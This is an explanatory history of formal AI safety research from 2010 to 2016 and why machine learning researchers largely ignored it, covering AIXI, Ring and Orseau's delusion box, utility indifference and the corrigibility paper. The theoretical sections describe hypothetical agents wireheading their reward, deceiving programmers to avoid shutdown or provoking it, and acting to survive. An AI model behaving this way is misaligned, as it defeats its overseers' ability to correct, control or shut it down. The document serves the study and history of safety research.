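# Why mainstream machine learning ignored formal AI safety research before 2016

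## Formal AI safety papers and the machine learning field, 2010–2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their designers never intended. Most of it today consists of experiments on large trained models, but between about 2010 and 2016 a good part of it was a small body of papers full of definitions, theorems and imaginary agents. In these papers, researchers studied what a machine far more capable than any that then existed would do about its goal, its reward and its off switch. Formal AI safety research is work of this kind, which states a safety problem of advanced AI as mathematics. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules, was growing very fast in the same years, but its researchers mostly did not read, cite or build on these papers.

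Asking why runs two questions together. A researcher could have ignored AI safety as a subject, or could have ignored only this mathematical way of studying it, and the reasons need not match. (Someone with no patience for theorems about imaginary machines may still care a great deal whether real ones are safe.)

### Agents, rewards and AIXI

The papers are about agents, meaning programs that repeatedly receive an observation and pick an action. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way things could go, and the agent picks the action that leads to the highest number on average, given what it believes. In *reinforcement learning*, the number comes from outside, as a reward signal the agent receives after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

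The most famous agent in this literature is AIXI, developed by Marcus Hutter, who moved to the Australian National University in 2006. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce as possibly the real one, and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can produce. It discards environments inconsistent with its observations, then takes the action with the highest average reward across the rest, using those weights. No computer can run it exactly. Hutter and Shane Legg also proposed a definition of intelligence under which AIXI ranks highest. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give the definition informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

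This made AIXI a convenient stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work a person can do. Nobody had built an AGI, so anyone who hoped to prove something about one needed a mathematical model of it. Hutter's group and others changed AIXI's assumptions one at a time. Everitt and colleagues list versions in which the agent can copy itself, rewrite itself, meet other agents or tamper with its observations.

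### The delusion box

The tampering case best illustrates the reasoning in these papers. It comes from Mark Ring, then at a research institute in Lugano, and Laurent Orseau in Paris. They start from a familiar problem. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, soon learns to drive in circles. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward signal without doing what the designers wanted. When the agent takes over the signal itself, the usual term is *wireheading*, after rats that neglected to eat so that they could keep activating a wire into the pleasure centres of their brains.

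Orseau and Ring published two papers in 2011, both with agents modelled on AIXI. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, they let the agent rewrite its own code and tested it on what they named the Simpleton Gambit. The *Simpleton Gambit* entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes this as an offer of enormous reward if the agent makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action, and a pure utility maximiser accepts it.

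In the companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave the agent control over its own senses. Everything the world sends to the agent first passes through a "delusion box". Each action combines an ordinary move in the world with a small program that the box runs on whatever comes back. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The agent is roughly like a robot that can hang any picture it likes in front of its own camera. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents, differing only in how they score and discount the future, would use the box.

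In Ring and Orseau's argument, a reinforcement learning agent uses the delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations. Its reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, for ever. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box, somewhere between 0 and 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p*, because it gives a reward of 1 with that probability and no less than 0 otherwise. Not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), because even in a world with no box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore does better by trying to use the box once *p* is larger than 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold is two thirds for an agent that expects 0.5 without the box, and about 91% for one that expects 0.9. An agent that expects more without the box has to be surer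 that the box exists, but never certain. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as the argument requires, and much of the argument depends on this assumption.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, and it needs less evidence to do so. It scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, whether or not it really has, and each step of delay halves the score. If faking those observations takes three steps and really reaching the goal takes ten, the fake is worth trying as soon as *p* exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than one per cent.

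The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly guesses its next observation. With a box that always outputs the same thing, it can guess correctly every time. The agent also discovers this early, because it makes fewer wrong guesses in learning that it is in some world with a box than in learning how the actual world behaves.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It scores by ruling out possible environments, so it does best on observations it thought unlikely. Output that the agent programmed itself doesn't help it rule out anything more about the world behind the box, so it goes back to observing the world. This claim is a little weaker than the other three, because Ring and Orseau argue only that an idealised version of the agent, which already knows the true environment, will not *consistently* use the box. They expect the learning version to act similarly. They also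 call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, which is fair.

The reinforcement learning agent overwrites only its reward and can still see everything else, while the goal-seeker and the predictor have to give up their view of the environment. This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can alter the agent's code. An agent with a guaranteed maximum reward can lose it only if its code changes. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to survive. They end by suggesting that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI. In a later paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, they let the environment edit the agent's memories as well, and proved that in some such environments an agent that acts at random earns reward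 while every deterministic agent earns none.

### Other goals, and the off switch

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey criticised the use of reward signals more generally. He argued that reinforcement learners aim to maximise expected reward, which differs from people's goals, so AGIs of this type will often work at cross-purposes to us. He proposed instead a "value learner", an agent that does not know its utility function at the start and treats its experience as evidence about it. Its designers have to specify what counts as evidence.

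Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, thought that the knowledge-seeking agent was too specialised to be much of an answer. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he proposed that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its experience and then compute utility from the model, not from the raw observations. He used his dogs as an illustration. When they are out of sight, he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, so he has reason to avoid delusions that would spoil the model. He showed in two worked examples that agents of this kind avoid delusions, but he gave no general proof. The designers must also describe the things that matter in advance, well enough for the agent to find them in a model it has not yet learned.

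Hutter's group later disputed the result. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample in which the utility function is defined on states of the world, as Hibbard wanted, but the state includes the reading on the agent's own corrupted reward channel. The agent gets maximum utility by clamping its reward to 1. According to the paper, Hibbard replied in private correspondence that his functions were different in spirit.

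A separate line of work began with the problem of shutting an AI down. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 (Burden 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI surrounded by explosives, with a person holding the detonator. A clever enough AI that intended to defect would disable the detonator first. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion by tying the detonation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusting the AI's utility function. For every possible world in which the event sets off the explosives, the adjustment subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds that share the same history but in which the event goes the other way. The two branches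 then have the same value, so the AI gains nothing by interfering. Armstrong warned that an AI that improves itself might undo the arrangement. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) adapted the method to agents that neither block nor encourage changes to their own values.

By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, had taken up the same problem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, gave the problem the name still used for it. A corrigible AI does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has its normal utility function if nobody presses the button and one that rewards shutting down if somebody does.

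Choosing the agent's reward for shutting down is difficult. Suppose that normal work is worth 10, that the programmers will press the button with probability one half, and that the agent can give up 1 to deceive them and cut that probability to a tenth. If the reward for shutting down is 2, honesty is worth 6 on average and deception 8.2. If the reward is 20, the agent no longer gains by deceiving the programmers, but it gains by provoking them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved that the first problem occurs in general when the reward is too low and the second when it is too high. Setting the reward equal to the value of normal work, as in Armstrong's indifference, removes both incentives in this small model. But Burden points out that an indifferent agent may still take large risks and then force its own shutdown in all but the best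 outcomes. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a solution, including that any new agents the system builds should also obey the button, and reported that they knew of no proposal that met all five.

Most of MIRI's other work in these years was more abstract still. MIRI turned to technical research as its main business in 2013, by the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later funded it. Its programme, which Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out, went by the name of agent foundations and dealt with idealised reasoning, self-reference and decision-making. Two of its problems come up repeatedly:

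- *Self-modification.* Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled an agent that must approve the construction of a successor much like itself. The obvious way of writing this down runs into a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that demands a proof before it acts cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does.
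- *Logical uncertainty.* Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Real reasoners don't. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concerns a reasoner that knows a program in full without knowing what the program outputs. How likely is it, say, that the digit of pi at position 10 to the power of 100 is a 7? About 10% seems right, though the answer is already fixed. By 2016, according to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the researchers could make a reasoner respect the known logical links between statements, or make it pick up patterns like this one, but found it hard to get both at once. A theory that did both, logical induction, followed later that year.

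### Machine learning in 2012

A machine learning researcher in 2012 usually began with a task and a set of examples, such as labeled photographs or emails that someone had sorted into spam and not spam. The researcher wrote a program with many adjustable numbers, had a computer tune them to reduce the errors on most of the examples, and then measured the error rate on the examples held back. If other people had used the same examples and the same score, the task was a *benchmark*, and a lower error rate than theirs counted as a result. The field also had plenty of mathematics, including theorems on how many examples a method needs before its error rate becomes reliable. Neural networks were one family of methods among several, and not the most fashionable. Reinforcement learning was a smaller specialty, whose standard tasks included finding a way through a grid and balancing a pole.

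In most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article, but in machine learning the conference paper was itself the publication. These papers were typically eight or nine pages long and approved by several anonymous reviewers. The two most important conferences were the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, called NeurIPS since 2018), held every December, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in the summer. NIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions.

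A 2012 NIPS paper described AlexNet, a program by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. That autumn it had won an annual competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in a thousand categories, and a program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a much larger gap than usual in the competition.

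AlexNet was a neural network, a stack of layers of simple units in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights, of which AlexNet had about 60 million. Its rivals relied on features that experts had designed by hand, such as ways of describing edges and textures. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels in under a week, on two video-game graphics cards. The basic idea was decades old, but as Burden notes, hardware now allowed researchers to build larger networks with many layers, hence the term *deep learning*.

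Within about two years nearly every serious entrant in the ImageNet competition was using a deep network, and speech recognition and translation were also moving to deep networks. Burden reproduces an estimate that the computing power behind the leading AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then about every six months until around 2015. Deep learning also spread to reinforcement learning. In 2013 the London company DeepMind presented a network that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, with changes in the score as its reward. By 2015 a later version played most of the games it was tried on at about the level of a human tester or better.

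## How far the papers were ignored, and how to test the explanations

DeepMind's Atari program, which did nothing but collect reward, appeared two years after Ring and Orseau's argument about what such a program would do if it could reach its own reward signal. This looked like the likeliest time for formal AI safety research to find readers in machine learning, but it mostly didn't. The extent to which it was ignored is harder to establish than people tend to assume, because low citation counts are normal for papers of this kind.

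### Who cited whom

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 paper that disputed Hibbard's result, has 23 citations in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. All of them date from 2016 or later, when AI safety was growing quickly, which probably raised the count. Still, 23 is respectable for an ordinary paper from a workshop or small conference, which gets a handful of citations, often from its own authors' later work. AlexNet has more than a hundred thousand, but it is a bad comparison because a few papers collect most of the citations in any field.

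The 2011 papers came from a small conference too, the fourth meeting on artificial general intelligence. The volume that contains *Learning What to Value* and both of Orseau and Ring's papers has 28 full papers and 26 short ones, which reviewers picked from 103 submissions. Machine learning ignored the other fifty or so papers as well, so some of the neglect needs no special explanation. Authors writing for a young conference can expect it, whatever their subject. MIRI's work is harder to count because the institute published much of it as technical reports on its own website, which databases of this kind mostly leave out.

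The papers had admirers, but a large share of those citing them were other people writing such papers, and that needs explaining. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a paper from what was then the Singularity Institute, cites Dewey, Ring and Orseau, and Hibbard in one footnote. Armstrong cited Dewey in 2015 and added that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally addressed the problem he was solving. Ring and Orseau's pair of papers also won the 2011 Solomonoff prize for AGI theory.

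The safety papers also cited little mainstream machine learning. Ring and Orseau list six references in the delusion box paper: two works by Hutter, two that Orseau wrote alone or with Ring, one by Jürgen Schmidhuber and one by Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. *Learning What to Value* lists eight, and none of the fourteen is a NIPS or ICML paper. Dewey's only mainstream AI reference is the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and he cites the 1995 edition, although a newer one discussed his subject. A machine learning researcher who came across either paper would have found almost no connection to work they already knew.

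### Not knowing, not caring and rejecting

A researcher may not cite a paper because they have never heard of it, because they know of it but don't care, or because they have thought about it and believe it is wrong. The bibliography looks the same in all three cases. A better conference or a more famous author can make more researchers aware of the paper, but does little to interest those who don't care. They usually see no use for the paper in their current work. Researchers who reject the argument need a better argument or new evidence to change their minds.

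The same person might both reject the mathematics and not care about the wider subject. Sorting people this way requires asking them.

### Kruel's emails

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere surveyed opinion on the future of AI in these years. The interviews by Alexander Kruel, an amateur who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, are a better source for longer answers in the respondents' own words. From 2011 to 2013 he emailed researchers a list of questions about the risks of AI and posted their answers. In his standard email, which Gyrodiot (2020) reprints in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he said that he was not a journalist, had no academic affiliation and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog.

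Kruel acknowledged that he had no sampling method. He wrote to people with many citations or a good reputation, people with Wikipedia entries, and people he found by searching for terms such as "AIXI" and "reinforcement learning". He also wrote to people they linked to from their own sites and people readers suggested. He planned to contact many hundreds. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never replied. Kruel (2011) reported in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that most of the experts he had contacted had not responded.

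Others wrote back only to decline. One cited company policy, and another replied that they were "a roboticist and not a futurist". A third said they knew too little about the subject to go on record, but might say more in a bar. One thought speculating about AI was a waste of time until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough.

LessWrong's wiki page *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people whose answers Kruel published. If he really wrote to many hundreds, that is about one in ten at best. On a generous count, perhaps six of the 36 worked in machine learning. The list also includes a Fields medallist, a historian, several veterans of older kinds of AI and a good number of AGI enthusiasts, Orseau among them. David Krueger, a deep learning student who came across the list in about 2015, later wrote in a memoir for his newsletter, The Real AI, that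 he had recognised four of the names: the statistician Larry Wasserman, the reinforcement learning researcher Michael Littman, Schmidhuber, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

Partway through, a reader suggested that Kruel ask whether the experts knew the theory behind AIXI. The reader's thought was that those who didn't might wrongly suppose that nobody had any idea how to design a self-improving machine. Four researchers with no stake in AIXI gave answers:

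- Donald Loveland, a retired pioneer of automated theorem proving, knew something of Solomonoff's theory but had not heard of Hutter until Kruel's email arrived. He thought it looked interesting.
- David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, replied only that his research did not relate to such questions.
- Pat Hayes, known for his work on representing knowledge in logic, was familiar with the theory and did not consider it "directly relevant to actual AI practice".
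- William Uther, who knew it best, said in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* (2012) that he knew some of the approximations to AIXI "quite well". The lesson he drew was that AI is hard, and that the real question is how to perform well enough with limited resources.

Four people are too few to generalize from, but the two who clearly knew the theory were also the two who set it aside. This counts against the view that ignorance was the whole problem.

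Kruel asked nothing about the safety papers themselves, so he did not learn whether any respondent had read about the delusion box. However, in the comments under *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he wrote that many respondents already knew the idea of making AI non-dangerous, and that some had heard of the Singularity Institute. One was surprised that he had not mentioned paperclips, a reference to the well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into them. Another, whom Kruel paraphrased without naming, considered the institute's people thoughtful and highly intelligent, but naive about the nature of human intelligence.

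The wording of one of Kruel's questions may, by accident, be the most useful thing in the series. He at first asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before trying to build AGI. This combines two questions, whether the danger matters and whether proof is a sensible response to it, and many people answered the second. In Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* (2011), Littman said no, because he did not think it was possible; after thousands of years of practice, humans aren't provably friendly to one another either. Leo Pape, a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group, wrote that proof is for mathematics and not for actual machines. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, accepted the subject but rejected the method. He told Kruel that AIs should go through standard quality assurance and testing, but that proving friendliness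 was "a pipe dream". Orseau took a similar view, up to a point, calling the problem "quite important" but doubting that "provably friendly" was possible at all.

After readers complained, Kruel dropped the word and asked how important it was to research the risks beforehand. Kevin Korb, who worked on Bayesian methods at Monash University, called this "the key issue in the ethics of AI", though he thought no project was near success. Others were still unconcerned. Different people answered the two versions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the apparent contempt for AI safety was contempt for the idea of proving a machine safe.

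Some of Kruel's readers also worried that he was doing harm. One feared that his emails would mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. When somebody proposed putting the AIXI question first, to show that Kruel knew the field, a commenter answered that even some of the more open-minded machine learning researchers considered AIXI and related ideas silly, and that the question would mark him as an outsider. This is a single unsourced remark, but it was made on a site where AIXI was popular. One version in the edit history of *Interview series on risks from AI* called the whole project "unreflective, poorly thought-out".

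The questions provoked some of the hostility, so the interviews probably exaggerate it. They also can't measure indifference, because indifferent researchers were unlikely to answer a stranger's emails. The best guess about these researchers comes from Schmidhuber. When Kruel asked him how aware AI researchers were of the risks, he answered, "Some are interested in this, but most don't think it's relevant right now."

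Littman is the clearest case of rejection. He put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at "epsilon", mathematicians' shorthand for next to nothing. He complained that after every robot demonstration somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and that in his experience the question stopped all useful discussion of the research. His view has stayed consistent since. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that he called dire predictions about computers turning on us "simply not realistic", and in 2025 he told a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2025) that people are in charge and programs are not. Littman specialized in reinforcement learning, the part of mainstream machine learning closest to Ring and Orseau's argument, but he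 was rejecting Skynet, and nobody had asked him whether an agent might tamper with its own reward.

### Montreal, 2013 to 2015

In his 2026 memoir, Krueger recalls joining the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, at what he considered the best place in the world for it. He already worried that AI might lead to human extinction. He expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. He found that, with a few alarming exceptions, they hadn't really thought about it.

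In the first conversation Krueger remembers, a labmate asked the table over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would probably eat the earth, and that what happened after that was hard to predict. The others looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

The mood changed after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines far more intelligent than people would probably wipe out humanity. According to Krueger, virtually all AI researchers found the press coverage ignorant and annoying, and took up the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, thought that people "read too much science fiction". He played down the concerns on Radio Canada, then posted the broadcast to the group's mailing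 list with an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit. Krueger objected, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio.

Krueger reproduces his first reply, which quotes a passage on corrigibility from the research agenda that went with the open letter. He added the last sentence of the abstract of the paper by Soares and colleagues, in which they say that the problem remains wide open. One of the best deep learning groups in the world had now been emailed a result from formal AI safety research. After that, ignorance of the work is a poor explanation, at least for that group. Krueger doesn't mention anyone opening the paper, and the argument he remembers best is Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent.

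Bengio had also met the AGI community before this. The preface to the proceedings of the 2014 AGI conference lists him as a keynote speaker on deep learning (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). Orseau was one of the two programme chairs, but that doesn't mean Bengio had read his papers.

Krueger took part in these events, but he is recalling them more than ten years later and is not neutral. He now runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI, according to *David Krueger on AI* from Chicago's Morning Answer. He admits that he doesn't remember the conversation over drinks very well. The email is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. He also describes only one laboratory, though a very important one.

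Generalisations about AI researchers' views depended on whom the writer chose to ask. Polhemus reports that in May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam asked Littman and three other researchers, wanting the view of people who really worked on AI. That same month, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) recommended a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who considered only full professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry, and found many who took the risk seriously. Naam and Alexander could both name eminent people, but neither had drawn a sample of the field.

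### Researchers who did pay attention

Some of the mainstream noticed the subject early. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 2009, included a few pages on whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race. It summarised Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, and make it last as the system learns and changes. A great many students owned the book, so the subject was easy to find by 2010, although most of the formal papers did not yet exist.

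Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, sent Kruel the warmest reply of anyone from the older generation. He called the goals of LessWrong "extremely important" and thought awareness of the risks was too low. He wanted work on safe AI to begin immediately, with slightly more funding than it had, and to grow as AGI came closer. He supported this work even though he put the probability of extinction from AI in this century at only 0.01%.

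The Future of Life Institute's 2015 agenda is the most important exception, because it drew on the formal papers themselves. The passage that Krueger copied out says that a system pursuing a task would rationally avoid being switched off, cites the corrigibility paper and calls work in the area "tractable and useful". A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, thanks Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. Its sections on goal stability, corrigibility and safe agent designs come after seven pages on subjects such as unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars and software verification. The survey was written partly for people who might apply for grants. Formal AI safety research thus appeared alongside respectable subjects and had a link to some funding.

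### What each explanation predicts

If the mathematics put machine learning researchers off, they should also have ignored equally formal papers by insiders. The field already had plenty of theorems, so this explanation only works if they disliked a particular kind of mathematics, about ideal agents that no computer can run. One case to check is the game-theoretic model of a robot unsure of its owner's goals, which Russell's group at Berkeley presented at NIPS, a mainstream machine learning conference, in 2016.

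Perhaps machine learning researchers ignored the papers because there was no system to run. If so, attention should have come once researchers could train a system that showed the problem, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed doing in 2016. It should also have gone to the researchers who had such a system rather than to the earlier theorists.

According to the venue explanation, the papers were ignored because they appeared where nobody looked. If so, the same authors should have done better at major conferences. Besides his two papers with Ring, Orseau published *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* in 2011 at an established conference on learning theory. Its agent is the kind that declines the delusion box, and Orseau proved that, for a certain class of planning horizons, it explores its world optimally in the long run. The paper did not become famous, but learning theory conferences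 also have a small audience, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

Another possible explanation is cultural. Researchers may have disliked the papers' association with people who talked about singularities and immortality. If so, they should have been more receptive to the same message from respectable speakers. Krueger recalls that Russell began to speak publicly at about the same time as Bostrom, and that it "didn't get the same attention". He seems to mean attention in general, though, and the test is whether Russell had more effect than Bostrom on other researchers.

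If people ignored the papers simply because AGI seemed too far away, they should have paid more attention when they expected human-level AI sooner. This should hold for individuals as well as the whole field, and Krueger fits it well. He put human-level AI about a century away until late 2012, when he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks. He then cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided within an afternoon to join a deep learning group. The dates Kruel collected allow a similar check on older researchers.

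If researchers ignored the papers because there was no money in the work, interest should have jumped after the first large grants, and again once companies had products whose misbehaviour drove customers away, whether or not anyone had changed their forecast of when advanced AI would arrive.

One possible explanation is that the papers weren't very good. If so, careful readers should have come away unimpressed. This is one of the few explanations with a direct test, because Open Philanthropy paid outside experts to read some of MIRI's work in 2016. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, became more concerned about AI risk after reading more about the wider case for it, and *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* covers why. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that "greater intelligence over more domains increases the risks". But his concern doesn't show that the papers were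 good, since the general case for worry can be right even if a particular set of theorems is useless.

People can also ignore a good paper that they know about and have nothing against. In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery *premature* if nobody can connect its implications, by a series of simple logical steps, to what the field already accepts. His main example was the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and colleagues that genes are made of DNA. Stent argued that geneticists had heard of it but at first could do little with it, because biologists believed that DNA was too monotonous to carry so much information.

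On this view, the reference lists of the 2011 papers are a sign of prematurity, because they include almost no work that connects the papers to ordinary machine learning. If a paper is premature, researchers who know it should leave it alone until the rest of the field catches up, and then return to it. They would not return to a weak paper. Any neglected paper can be called premature, and only what happens later can settle whether it was. A field can also catch up with an idea without returning to the paper, if someone else has rediscovered the idea in the meantime.

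### Events from 2012 to 2023

These are the dates on which one or more of the suspected causes changed:

- **2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition by a wide margin.
- **2013:** DeepMind presents its first Atari results, and MIRI makes technical research its main business.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind. *Superintelligence* comes out.
- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter and research agenda, and distributes grants from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk. OpenAI starts up in December.
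- **2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy funds both MIRI and a new centre under Russell at Berkeley.
- **2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train a simulated robot to do a backflip from human judgements of short video clips.
- **2020:** OpenAI releases GPT-3, a language model that can do many tasks without special training.
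- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November.
- **2023:** In March, Musk and others call for a six-month pause on AI development, and soon afterwards Hinton resigns from Google, as Rotman, the University of Toronto's management school, recounts. In May some 300 experts sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Krueger says that the statement was his idea.

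Comparing the years before and after 2016 does not show why researchers became interested in safety, because several things changed that year. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, which many experts had expected to take another decade, so human-level AI looked nearer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on AI accidents co-written by researchers at leading company laboratories, gave the subject respectable advocates and a list of experiments. Funding for safety research grew, and safety papers reached major conferences. A researcher who became interested that year could have been responding to any of these changes, and may not have known which.

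Natural tests, events in which one suspected cause changed while most of the others stayed the same, are more useful. *Superintelligence* comes close to being one, because in 2014 it made the subject famous without making it easier to run experiments on. In Montreal, it led to a long quarrel on a mailing list but no visible change in anybody's research. The Future of Life Institute's agenda is a less clean test, since it came with both respectability and grants. Hinton's resignation in 2023 is a test on one person. He had been among the most respected people in the field for a decade, he did not need a grant, and no theorem had changed his mind. He cited the speed of progress: "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now."

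## Uncomputable models and guarantees that hold only in the limit

Hinton began to worry because he saw programs improving, but the formal safety papers of 2010 to 2016 had no such program to watch. Many were about AIXI or its close relatives, which no computer can run, and their theorems often described what an agent does eventually, without saying when. Either feature might lead a researcher who builds things to stop reading, even one who cares about safety. But these features can explain only the neglect of the mathematics, so researchers who also ignored newspaper articles about AI risk must have had another reason.

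### The AIXI equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action that AIXI takes at time *t* in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- **2 to the power −ℓ(*q*).** Here *q* is a computer program that might be producing everything the agent sees, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.
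- **The sum over *q*.** This adds up the weights of all programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly what it has observed so far, followed by one particular imagined future. A program that gets a single past observation wrong drops out. The total measures how plausible that future is.
- **The bracket.** This is the reward the agent would collect in that future, up to *m* steps ahead.
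- **The alternating sums and maxima.** The agent acts, the world responds, and so on. At each imagined step the agent averages over all the responses the world could give and picks the action with the best average. The "arg max" at the far left picks out the first action of the best plan, and the agent takes it.

Suppose that only two programs fit the past. The 10-bit program pays 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. The 12-bit program pays 3 for the right button and nothing for the left. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8. The left button is then worth 0.8 on average and the right one 0.6, so AIXI presses left. It would press right if that button paid 5 instead of 3. Whichever button it presses, the reward rules out one of the two programs, which is the only way AIXI learns here. The full equation applies the same procedure to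 every possible program.

Veness and colleagues say that AIXI is not an algorithm, and compare it to principles in statistics that define the best behaviour assuming unlimited computing power.

### Why no computer can calculate it

The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. In this theory, a computer that can run any program is given random coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence. Coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so simple sequences, which short programs can output, get more of the probability.

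*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number could be 4, or it could be 5 if the street uses only 1 and the primes. Programs for both patterns fit the houses he has seen, but the counting program is shorter, so 4 gets most of the probability and 5 gets a little. If the next house is number 5, the counting program is ruled out.

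An exact calculation has to find every program whose output begins with the sequence. One could run all programs side by side, a little at a time. After an hour, some will have printed the sequence, and their weights are added to the total. Others will have printed something else and can be discarded. The rest will still be running and will have printed too little to tell. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a running program will ever finish, and the same obstacle applies to whether it will ever print a given sequence. The total therefore rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go.

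Some uncomputable models are harder to approximate than others, and Jan Leike, then a doctoral student of Hutter's, worked with him to find out how hard AIXI is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) set a minimum standard for an ideal agent: there should be a program that gives provisional answers which get closer and closer to the right one. A user could stop the program at any time, but would never know if it had run for long enough. They thought that a model below this standard would be "useless to guide practical research". Solomonoff's predictions meet the standard, but AIXI, as Hutter had defined it, does not. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and no program can reliably detect the tie. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by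 changing the definition of value and letting the agent choose an action within a small margin of the best one. The revised agent meets the standard, but a user still can't know when its answers have become good.

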